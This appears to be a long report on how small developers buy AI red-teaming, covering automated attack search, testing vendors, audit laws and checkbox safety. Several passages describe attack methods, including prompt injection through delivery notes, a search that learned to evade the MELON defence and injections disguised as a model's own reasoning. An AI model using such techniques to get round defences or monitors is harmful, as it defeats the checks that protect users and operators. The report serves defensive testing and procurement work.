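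The search started with prompts its developers had collected from research papers and vulnerability databases. Without these prompts, it found 28 vulnerabilities in four of the six categories. Much of the search's breadth therefore came from earlier human work.

The categories are also broad. A reply can count as disclosing private data even if the model made up the personal details, as long as they are realistic. This could matter in some products, but for the refund firm it is very different from revealing a real customer's address.

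Similar doubts apply to the paper's savings estimate. Wei and colleagues estimate that, for each vulnerability, automation costs $12.50 and saves 3.9 hours of expert work. They also give 3.9 as the ratio between the two discovery rates (47 divided by 12). The match may be a coincidence, but a buyer should not base a budget on the savings estimate.

Software can try more combinations of risk, language and phrasing than a person can type. This study makes it plausible that the extra coverage exposes more kinds of failure, but its comparison with experts is too weak to show how many more. The study also tested a general model rather than a product with its own rules. For the refund assistant, an expert who reads the returns policy might think of risk categories that the software was never given.

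### New attacks and new kinds of failure

An automated search can produce new wording without producing a new method of attack. Nasr and colleagues looked through their successful search attacks and found encodings, unusual languages, different file formats and text disguised as system messages. They noticed no completely new strategy at a glance.

The search worked much better when people gave it details of the defence. One of the defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. If it does, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. Without this information, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3. When the team gave it a full description of the defence, the search soon produced, on its own, instructions that applied only during the real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

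GPT-Red provides better evidence that software can discover new kinds of attack. During training, it learned to write injected text that resembled the target's own reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's instructions as conclusions it had already reached. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, although another research group found it independently around the same time. In tests, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, after training on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

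Software can therefore discover a new type of attack, at least with a very large training budget. Finding a new type of harm is a separate problem, which GPT-Red didn't have to solve because its developers set its goals. They also decided which part of the target's input it could change.

Human testers may notice dangerous behavior that nobody asked them to look for. For example, the refund assistant might tell a customer to keep using an overheating phone charger until the replacement arrives. A person testing refunds might recognize the danger, but an automated search that scores only refunds would discard the conversation as a failed attack. This advantage is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies measures how often human testers make such discoveries.

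### Judging harm

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends automation as a way to cover more risks but treats human judgement as essential. It says people contribute knowledge of specialised fields, an understanding of different cultures, and emotional intelligence, which matters when, for example, testers assess how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. The recommendations are based on a large professional team's experience, not a controlled comparison, so they cannot show how much worse software would have done. But Microsoft also develops the automation tool PyRIT, and has no obvious reason to understate what automation can do.

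Researchers who build automated attackers have also lacked a general way to tell whether an attack caused harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write attacks for goals stated in ordinary language, including goals unlike those in its training. The researchers used Garak's detectors to score the results for these unfamiliar goals. They would have preferred human evaluation, but judging whether the target model's replies were really harmful required specialised expertise.

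Zhang and colleagues compare red-teaming with content moderation. Human moderators develop expertise in subjects such as violence and terrorism, which helps them decide what to remove. Automated moderation has removed pictures of women breastfeeding that broke no rules and failed to detect hate speech on Facebook during the crisis in Myanmar. An automated red-teaming judge could make similar mistakes when harm depends on local context.

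Some attacks can be scored without such expertise. AgentDojo's software, for example, checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. Automatic scoring still failed sometimes in the contest, and human judges had to decide appeals. The refund firm needs human judgement most for replies such as advice about a dangerous product or a message to a bereaved customer.

Heavy use of automation might also make human testers worse at their work. Zhang and colleagues argue that relying on it too much can reduce testers' ability to shape the work and make meaningful decisions, and that companies focused only on efficiency miss chances to develop testers' skills. They do not measure any loss of skill, and their argument rests mainly on what happened to content moderators. They want automation to support people, for example by helping to train new testers.

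The refund firm has no expert testers whose skills could decline, but its staff may never develop those skills. An engineer who only forwards a scorecard will learn little about how the assistant fails. Spending an afternoon attacking the assistant by hand will make the engineer better at choosing goals for the testing software and spotting that software's mistakes.

### The verdict, part by part

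| Part of "match" | Library scan | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Success at a set goal | No. It can miss most of the failures that search finds in the same target. | Roughly, for prompt injection. It is close to a strong individual, and the best 2026 system beats typical contest attacks. A large crowd may still find more. |
| Speed and cost | Better than people for repeated checks. | Cheaper for each attempt, but set-up and review can use up much of the saving. |
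| Breadth | Wide coverage of known attacks, and none of the product's own rules unless someone adds them. | Probably wider than one person within the categories it receives. The comparison with experts is weak. |
| New kinds of failure | No, because its attacks already exist. | It can find new attacks. No study here shows it finding harms that nobody had specified. |
| Judging harm | Only where a simple rule is enough. | No better, because it depends on the same kinds of judge. |

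If the refund firm can afford only a few days of an expert's time, it should first run the scan and an adaptive search for wrong refunds. The expert can then start from those results and spend the time on the returns policy, the assistant's permissions and the harms nobody thought to list.

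## What do commercial testing firms sell, and why do developers buy it?

The refund firm has no red-teamer on its staff, so it would have to buy those few days of an expert's time. Testing companies also sell subscriptions to scanning software, contests in which strangers attack a product for prizes, and assessments against a written standard:

| Service | Access the client gives | Duration | What the client receives | Price |
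|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning subscription | A connection to the model or product | As long as the client subscribes | Findings ranked by severity, a dashboard, a report to export | Anaconda offers a limited number of free tests, then a paid subscription |
| Expert engagement | A working copy of the product, its rules, sometimes its code or weights | An agreed number of days or weeks | A written report of failures that a person has checked | Usually by private quote |
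| Prize contest | A copy of the product that outsiders can safely attack | A fixed period | The attacks that worked | Prizes plus the organiser's costs |
| Assessment against a standard | Policies, records and test results | Often repeated every year | A report or certificate | Usually by private quote |

Because most suppliers quote privately, a small firm cannot easily tell in advance whether it can afford a test.

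### Scans, experts, contests and assessments

Enkrypt AI sells scanning by subscription. It now belongs to Anaconda, which distributes vetted packages for the programming language Python. Help Net Security's *Anaconda combines agent swarms with autonomous security testing* (2026) reports that the software tests models, agents and MCP servers with more than 300 categories of attack, adapting as it goes. An MCP server offers tools to a model through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The refund firm might use one to connect its assistant to the order system. Anaconda also sells guardrails that approve, change or block risky behaviour while a product runs.

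In December 2026 Anaconda announced a free version called AI SafetyCheck. According to Help Net Security's *Anaconda Vulnerability Remediation tests Python security fixes in customer environments* (2026), customers can use it to test chatbots, MCP servers and AI skills for security, behavioural and compliance risks. The free version covers a limited number of tests, and Enkrypt AI's full service requires a paid subscription.

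Dreadnode, whose red-teaming agent attacked Llama Scout, sells a similar service. Its platform runs more than 100 known attack strategies, according to CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that is buying Dreadnode. Staff who correct one of the platform's verdicts can record their reasons.

A buyer cannot compare Enkrypt AI's 300 categories with Dreadnode's 100 strategies, because the two numbers count different things. The buyer also cannot tell from either number how much of the testing would concern refunds. A free trial on the refund assistant would be more informative, provided the buyer already knows of a few failures and checks whether the scan finds them.

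A client that hires expert testers is paying for their time. The client explains the product's rules and hands over a working copy, and the testers attack it for the agreed period and write up what they found. The refund firm should ask for the full conversations and the final state of the test orders as well as the report, so that its engineer can repeat each attack after a fix.

Some expert services cover ordinary software flaws instead. Anaconda launched one alongside AI SafetyCheck. Customers confidentially submit a list of vulnerabilities in the Python packages they use, and Anaconda's experts and AI agents decide whether to upgrade each package, adapt an existing fix or write a new one. They test the result against the customer's environment and return it with a record of the changes. The refund assistant probably depends on Python packages, so its developers might need this service,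 but it would not protect the assistant against a persuasive delivery note.

Contests suit products that many people can attack at once. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran paid an average of $500 in prizes per challenge. At that rate, the refund firm could set four challenges (a wrong refund, a leaked address, an altered order and an abusive reply) for $2,000. The full cost would be higher, because someone would still have to build a copy of the shop with invented customers, settle disputes about who had won, and attract enough good attackers to an unknown company's product.

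In an assessment against a standard, an assessor compares the client's policies, records and test results with a list of requirements. One such standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents. Depending on the standard, the assessor may attack the product, examine someone else's test results or only check that a testing procedure exists. Buyers need to know which of these an assessment includes before they can compare prices.

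### Four testing companies find buyers

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes the open-source tool of the same name. Promptfoo had just over 20 employees and had raised $23 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* puts its reported valuation at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025. The companies did not disclose the price.

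OpenAI (2026) says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools, though "use" could mean anything from one engineer's experiment to a test before every release. OpenAI plans to build the testing into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents. Businesses hesitate to give agents access to real work without some evidence that the agents are safe, so built-in tests should make Frontier easier to sell. OpenAI also promises reports that document testing and help customers meet compliance expectations. The planned tests check whether agents break their owner's policies, which is the refund firm's main worry.

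Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August to add security, governance and compliance to its platform (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). By October, Anaconda's customers could get vetted packages, 77 open-source models, red-teaming and guardrails from one supplier. This saves a small team several contracts, but the company testing a model may also have supplied it.

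In September, Beacon Software bought Haize Labs, whose team had worked with frontier laboratories on red-teaming and safeguards. Beacon is a Toronto holding company that owns small software businesses, and it wants the team mainly to work with those businesses.

CrowdStrike announced its agreement to buy Dreadnode in early November. It did not disclose the price, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of $95 million. The same report gives a price of $400 million for Fiddler AI, which CrowdStrike is also buying and which monitors agents in use. CrowdStrike sells software that protects companies' systems while they run, and it plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into recommended settings for that software. If this works, a customer that discovers a dangerous kind of delivery note could block it before retraining the model. *CrowdStrike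 mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (Exame, 2026) cautions that the announced integrations are plans and not independent evidence of effectiveness. CrowdStrike expected to complete both purchases in the quarter that ends in January 2027.

OpenAI, Anaconda and CrowdStrike all plan to offer testing as part of a larger platform, which is convenient for developers who already use that platform. A developer like the refund firm, which runs an open-weight model on its own machines, may have to pay for features it does not need or go back to the open tools.

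### A model developer that owns the test

Developers can use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors', so OpenAI's purchase of the tool gives it influence over those comparisons. None of the coverage of the deal suggests that OpenAI has changed the tool to favour itself, but a bias could develop unintentionally.

OpenAI could, for example, train its models to resist the attacks in Promptfoo's library. This would be sensible safety work, similar to what OpenAI already does with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. But its models would then do better on Promptfoo's tests than on attacks from elsewhere, and a rival's models that had not been trained on the library would look worse by comparison. The default judge may also misclassify refusals by another company's model if OpenAI's engineers have checked it mainly on their own models' replies.

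Test results are valuable too. Any model developer would be interested in a record of successful attacks on a rival's model, as a fraudster would be in attacks on the refund assistant. Suppliers could plausibly reuse customers' results, since CrowdStrike says that Dreadnode's testing data will strengthen SafeMind, CrowdStrike's own family of models. Before connecting a product to a hosted scanner, a customer should find out who can see the results, how long the supplier keeps them and whether it trains models on them.

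Promptfoo's open code gives users some protection because they can inspect changes, compare versions and keep an old copy if they dislike a new one. However, an old copy becomes less useful as new attacks appear. OpenAI has said it will continue the open-source project, but some new features could still appear only in Frontier.

Model developers owned testing tools before this deal. Microsoft, for example, maintains PyRIT and makes models, including Phi-4. A firm choosing between models can reduce its dependence on any one owner by repeating the comparison with a second tool, using a judge from a company whose models are not in the comparison, and reading a sample of the replies.

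### One specialist team for 45 companies

A company can also deal with the shortage of specialists by buying a firm that employs them, as Beacon did with Haize Labs. Beacon owns 45 software companies, which together serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, "from campgrounds to construction companies" (Dina, 2026, *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong*). Haize Labs' team becomes Beacon's applied AI research group, and one of its priorities is infrastructure that all of Beacon's companies can reuse. Haize Labs co-founder Leonard Tang will lead work on an AI operating system that Beacon deploys across those companies.

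Beacon already shares other resources among the companies it buys. They keep their brands and teams, while Beacon handles accounting and other back-office work and gives them access to technical experts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that sells booking software to campgrounds could not justify hiring a red-teamer, but 45 companies together might have enough work for several.

Sharing works best for tasks that hardly change from one product to the next. The team can set up the scanner once, maintain a single library of attacks and check how accurate the judge is. If several companies use the same component to connect their agents to databases, one fix can protect all of them. The team still has to learn from each company which refunds, bookings or changes to records its agent is allowed to make.

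The team could have little time for each company. If nine people divided their time equally among 45 companies, each company would get about one day a week of one person's time. Beacon also wants the group to build products, which would leave less time for testing. Shared infrastructure spreads mistakes as well as fixes, so a flaw the team misses could affect many of the companies' customers.

The refund firm could use this team only if Beacon bought the firm, but it could copy the idea. A trade association or a group of companies with similar products could hire a tester together and share the cost of attacks and test environments. They would need confidentiality rules, especially if they compete, because a weakness in one refund assistant probably exists in the others.

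The deal may also leave fewer specialists available to companies outside the group. Haize Labs used to run a pro bono programme for small businesses. If its team now works mainly for Beacon, those businesses will have lost a source of expert help.

### Customers, boards and insurers

A developer may buy a test to find failures, but often it buys one because someone else wants proof that a test took place. Suppose a retail chain is considering the refund assistant, and its security staff ask the developer in a questionnaire whether an independent party has tested it. The developer could send a log of its own PyRIT runs, but the chain would more readily accept a report from an outside company. If the contract is worth much more than the test costs, the developer has a reason to pay for the test even if it doesn't expect to learn anything.

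Insurers have a similar problem, because they have little history for estimating how often an AI agent will cause a loss. They can ask for a test, or for certification against a standard such as AIUC-1, and either can help them turn down the worst risks. To set a price, they would also need to know how test results relate to later claims, but agents that handle money have not been in use for long.

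Sellers appeal to these needs. CrowdStrike advertises reports that help a team decide whether to launch. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told prospective customers of Fiddler AI's monitoring that "the model did it" would not satisfy a regulator or a board. These pitches show what sellers think customers want, but a survey of what customers ask for would be stronger evidence.

Sellers also create demand by publishing alarming figures. In October 2026, Anaconda cited Enkrypt AI research that had scanned 25,264 MCP servers, containing more than 268,210 tools, and reported a vulnerability rate of 73%. In December, the reported rate was 48% across more than 64,000 servers. If both percentages refer to servers, and the later total includes the earlier one, only about 32% of the newly added servers had a vulnerability. The new servers may have been that much safer, Enkrypt AI may have changed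 its definition of a vulnerability, or the 73% may have referred to tools. The percentages also don't measure how serious the vulnerabilities were, so the refund firm should not use either figure to estimate its own risk.

### Which legal duties reach a small developer?

Illinois has gone furthest among the US states in requiring outside checks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, became law in July 2026. Its engrossed text, a version from before the governor signed it, requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year. A company falls into that group if it meets both of these conditions:

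- It trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.
- It had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

A chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed Act, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), gives the same starting date, and Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), gives the same revenue threshold.

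The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which is different from red-teaming its model. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The auditor examines the relevant documents, including unredacted versions of those the developer published. It then reports whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

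An auditor could do all this without attacking the model. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer's reports on new models must state how much outside evaluators were involved. Those provisions give large developers a reason to hire testers, but the text sets no minimum for outside testing.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a move from making companies document their risk management to making them demonstrate that it works. But as of July 2026, Illinois was still the only state with a third-party audit requirement for AI, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires independent audits. DLA Piper mentions two measures that could lead to more audit requirements: a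 draft federal bill that would have the government license organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of such a system.

In September, California then passed SB 813, which concerns the supply of assessors. According to the official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill requires a state agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The summary lists duties for the agency and these organisations, but no duty for a developer to hire one.

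Earlier versions of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to do so. If a certified model caused an injury or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. For a small company, that legal advantage might have been worth more than the test itself. The legislature removed the provision. A later version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, defined a "covered audit" as either a check that an AI system complied with state law or an assessment against an advanced safety standard. At one stage, SB 813 would have taken effect only if a separate bill on registering AI auditors, AB 1405, also became law. The summary of the final version omits that condition. A register would help small developers find an auditor but would not by itself require them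 to commission an audit.

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring red-teaming. Article 55 obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The refund firm modifies somebody else's model, using a tiny fraction of that computation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original.

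The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and those rules can apply to a company of ten people. Once the rules take effect, a provider of software that screens applicants will have to test it before putting it on the market and make it resistant to outsiders' attempts to manipulate it. The provider can generally carry out the required assessment itself. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include handling shop refunds.

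| Law | Who has the duty | What the law requires | Does it reach the refund firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, with records | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of systems for listed uses, including small companies | Testing before sale, and resistance to attack | No, but they would reach a similar firm that sold hiring software |
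| Illinois SB 315, audit duty | Developers above both the computing and revenue thresholds | A yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | A state agency and the organisations it selects | A system for approving assessors | No |

Illinois places a few duties on frontier developers with less revenue, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether these apply to companies that fine-tune models. A model's computing total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a firm that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model might have to argue that it had not itself trained a frontier model. Even if it lost that argument, it would not need an audit. Its main duties would be to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

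An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, matters more to the refund firm. It applies if the firm serves shoppers in the EU, because the assistant handles customers' names and addresses. Article 32 lists regular testing of security measures among the steps a company should take where appropriate. The Regulation does not mention prompt injection or require an outside tester, but after a leak, a firm that had never tested whether its assistant would reveal an address could struggle to defend its security measures.

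Airia (2026), which sells AI governance software, argues that the Illinois duties will reach other companies through contracts and procurement. This could happen to a company that supplies a large AI developer with data or security services. The argument is less convincing for an ordinary customer of a large developer, because the Illinois audit covers the developer's own risk management and not its customers' products. Large customers may still begin to routinely ask for independent reports, but the retail chain's request would be a commercial demand that the refund firm could negotiate.

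### Containment and liability

Testing an agent can do real damage. The refund assistant can move money, and a version with email or web access could contact people who have nothing to do with the test. The firm can give a tester permission to attack only its own systems, not those of its payment processor, a delivery company or a stranger whose server the agent happens to reach.

The contract should therefore name the systems the tester may attack and state who is responsible for isolating them. The safest arrangement is a separate copy of the product with invented orders, passwords that work only there, and outside connections limited to an agreed list. Each side can easily assume the other has checked these restrictions, so one named person should try to break out of the test environment before the attacks begin. Someone on each side should also have the authority to stop the test at any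 time.

The refund firm also needs to protect information from the tests, since a test log may include customers' addresses and will certainly include instructions for defrauding the shop. The Illinois Act is a useful model because it lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require them to work on its premises and keep what they learn confidential. The refund firm could ask an expert for similar terms, but it has much less bargaining power with a hosted scanning service and will probably have to accept the supplier's standard conditions or use invented data.

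Liability is harder to settle. Suppose the tester's attack causes the assistant to send hundreds of false cancellation requests to a delivery company's live system. The tester chose the attack, but the refund firm connected the assistant to the live system and may have told the tester that the system was a copy. The two can agree by contract which of them pays, but that doesn't stop the delivery company from making a claim against either.

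A tester can cover such losses only up to the value of its assets and insurance, so the developer should ask for proof of insurance and check whether its own policy covers deliberate attacks. It should also check whether the contract caps the tester's liability, because a cap equal to the fee would leave the developer to pay for almost all of a large accident. The contract should require whoever first notices that an attack has reached an outside system to stop the test, preserve the logs and tell the other party at once. It should also name the person who will contact the affected company.

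## Does paying outsiders to test produce safety or only paperwork?

A contract can settle who pays for an accident, but it cannot make a tester search hard. Suppose the refund firm buys a week of testing, gets a clean report and forwards it to the retail chain. The report could be the same whether the tester attacked the assistant all week and found nothing or sent a few well-known jailbreaks on Monday and stopped. In the second case, the firm has bought checkbox safety, which is testing that is done to satisfy a buyer, law or standard and leaves the system's actual risk largely unchanged.

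### How a test turns into paperwork

Nobody has to lie for this to happen. The usual way of buying a test gives both sides reasons to prefer a mild report.

The client chooses and pays the tester, so a tester who hopes for more work or a recommendation has a reason not to embarrass the client. The tester may not notice this influence, because many replies are borderline. For example, if the assistant half-promises a refund, the tester can report that as a failure or leave it out.

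The client also sets the scope of the test. The refund firm wants to close its sale, so it may submit the chat window for testing but leave out the delivery notes, especially if its engineer already suspects that the notes are a weakness. The tester has little reason to object, since a narrow test is less work. Everything in the report would be true, but the retail chain could easily assume that it covers the whole product.

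The client also decides who sees the results. Suppose a competent tester has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw. A firm that hires one tester will get a clean report 40% of the time. If it hires three who work independently and shows customers only the best report, that report will be clean 78% of the time (1 − 0.6^3). Few small firms can afford three testers, but any of them can run a free scanner with different settings and keep the best score.

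Finally, a client without safety staff cannot tell a thorough test from a shallow one. If a careful tester charges $20,000, a careless one charges $5,000 and their reports look alike, most clients will choose the cheaper test. Careful testers then have to cut their hours or lose business. In EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says that no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm exists and that businesses struggle to identify capable ones. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* describes the same problem among large companies. Both articles announce accreditation schemes, whose organisers have a reason to stress the problem, but a firm of ten people is unlikely to be better at choosing a tester than a large company.

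### What critics of AI red-teaming found

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues published the best-known version of this criticism, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, in January 2024. They asked whether red-teaming was becoming "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They examined six exercises they could find in public reports, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

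Red-teaming goals were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour, and time limits affected which harms testers looked for. Some crowdworkers in Anthropic's exercise kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that took more work to elicit may have gone untested. A commercial tester with one week to produce a report has a similar reason to collect easy failures.

Readers of the published results could not judge how hard the testers had tried. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and only Anthropic released a full set of attacks. Organisers usually disclosed what they had spent on crowdworkers but not on expert teams. No standard required them to report any of this.

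Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to presenting it as an answer to every risk. Their evidence fits the paperwork argument because it shows that outsiders could not tell a serious exercise from a token one. However, it does not show that the exercises were token, and it comes from a few well-known organisations rather than small firms buying tests.

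They also cite an older warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who think of it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. The refund firm's engineer would probably tell a colleague about the delivery notes, but might not mention them to a tester whose report is going to a customer.

Later work has answered only part of the criticism. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red-teaming works, and responds with case studies from the company's own tests. The case studies describe what testers did in much more detail, but they come from an in-house team that does not depend on winning its next client. In July 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* found that most efforts still focused narrowly on technical vulnerabilities in models, and argued that red-teaming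 is only a small part of the tools AI safety and security need.

Scanning with a public tool is not a substitute for open-ended red-teaming, in which qualified experts look for kinds of risk nobody has listed yet. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, including whether a company commits to open-ended red-teaming by third parties. NVIDIA's policy describes its scanner, Garak, as a public project to which volunteers add new attacks. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA 0% on this criterion because the volunteers catalogue more examples of known types of weakness, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection.

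The score is fair on its own terms, but it does not measure how well Garak finds the weaknesses it looks for. NVIDIA also scored 10% for open-ended red-teaming by its own staff, which brought its combined score to 7%. That was not unusual, since none of the 12 companies had a combined score above 10%. Stelling and colleagues graded only written commitments, so a company that hires outside experts without promising to do so would get no credit. The refund firm can truthfully tell a customer that it tested for known attacks with Garak, but it can't describe that scan as an independent search for unknown risks.

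The study also illustrates how hard it is to be independent in a small field. SaferAI, where its authors work, helped write the policy of G42, which came third among the companies they graded. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for bias. Customers who receive a testing company's report rarely get a similar disclosure or the reasons behind its findings.

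### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

No published experiment appears to have varied who chooses and pays an AI tester, but one did so for pollution auditors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The written safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

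Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were skipping the work. Plants under the existing system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

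- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees for each audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

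Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the backcheck readings were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant without its reading seeming implausibly low. Almost three-quarters fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks.

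The new system closed most of the gap. Combining the paper's estimates for all the pollutants gives these approximate figures:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the backcheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the missing audits, the improvement shrank only from 23 percentage points to 19. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firm reported more truthfully when its income did not depend on the plant it was auditing.

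A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations, at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. Honest reports made such penalties more likely, so the dirtiest plants had the most reason to clean up.

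Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, and they warn that the results may not apply in other industries or countries. But the experiment does show that audits can lack most of their value even when auditors are certified, face limits on repeat work and risk removal.

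AI testing differs from Gujarat's pollution audits in three ways. A backcheck measures the same pollutant at the same chimney, but two honest red-teamers may find different failures, so a missed failure does not prove that a tester cut corners. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant, while the retail chain can only refuse to buy the assistant. A plant's pollution harms its neighbours, but a wrong refund costs the shop its own money, so a shop that tests an assistant for its own use has a good reason to want accurate results. A developer that sells the assistant to other shops has less reason, unless its contracts make it pay for their losses.

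### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example closer to AI. Since 2023, it has required employers who use automated tools to make hiring decisions to commission an independent bias audit. Auditors calculate impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can meet the audit requirement with a poor result.

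*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the law to show how much an audit requirement can leave open. The city's rules specify what auditors should report and which data they should use, but auditors largely decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules normally call for data from the employer's own use of the tool, but in some circumstances allow data from other employers. An audit can therefore describe how the tool treated another employer's applicants, much as a published safety test of an open-weight model can describe the model before the refund firm changed it.

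Auditors have also found problems with the official measurements. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits made under the law while building software to automate the required tests, and found difficulties with the data requirements, the range of demographic groups, the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data. Both work for Eticas.ai, an auditing company with an interest in more thorough audits, but they also know from direct experience what the minimum involves. If software can produce most of a legally sufficient audit, competition will tend to push price and effort towards that minimum.

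Bias audits are only partly comparable to red-teaming. A bias audit calculates prescribed statistics from past decisions, whereas a red-teamer has to invent ways to make the tool fail, so a rule that listed the required attacks would leave out much of the job. New York's experience is most relevant to the fixed parts of a purchased test, such as running a scanner and filling in a standard questionnaire.

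### The case for buying a test anyway

For many small developers, the realistic alternative to a commercial test is no test, rather than the thorough one critics usually compare it with. Almost 30% of the respondents in LangChain's survey did not evaluate their agents at all. Even a shallow test can therefore be worth its price. Suppose the refund assistant has a flaw that would eventually cost $50,000, and a $2,000 scan has a 30% chance of finding it. If the firm fixes what the scan finds, its expected loss falls from $50,000 to $35,000, or $37,000 including the price of the scan.

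That calculation assumes that a clean report changes nobody's behaviour. If the retail chain stops having a person approve large refunds because of the report, and the undetected flaw then costs $100,000, the expected total becomes $72,000. The firm and its customer would then have been better off without the test. So a shallow test helps when people treat a clean result as weak evidence, but does harm when they drop other precautions because of it.

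Checklists also do more good than critics tend to acknowledge. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, so people with no skill can exploit an assistant that fails against one. Under NVIDIA's safety policy, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, a Garak scan is a highest-priority assessment before the company releases a model.

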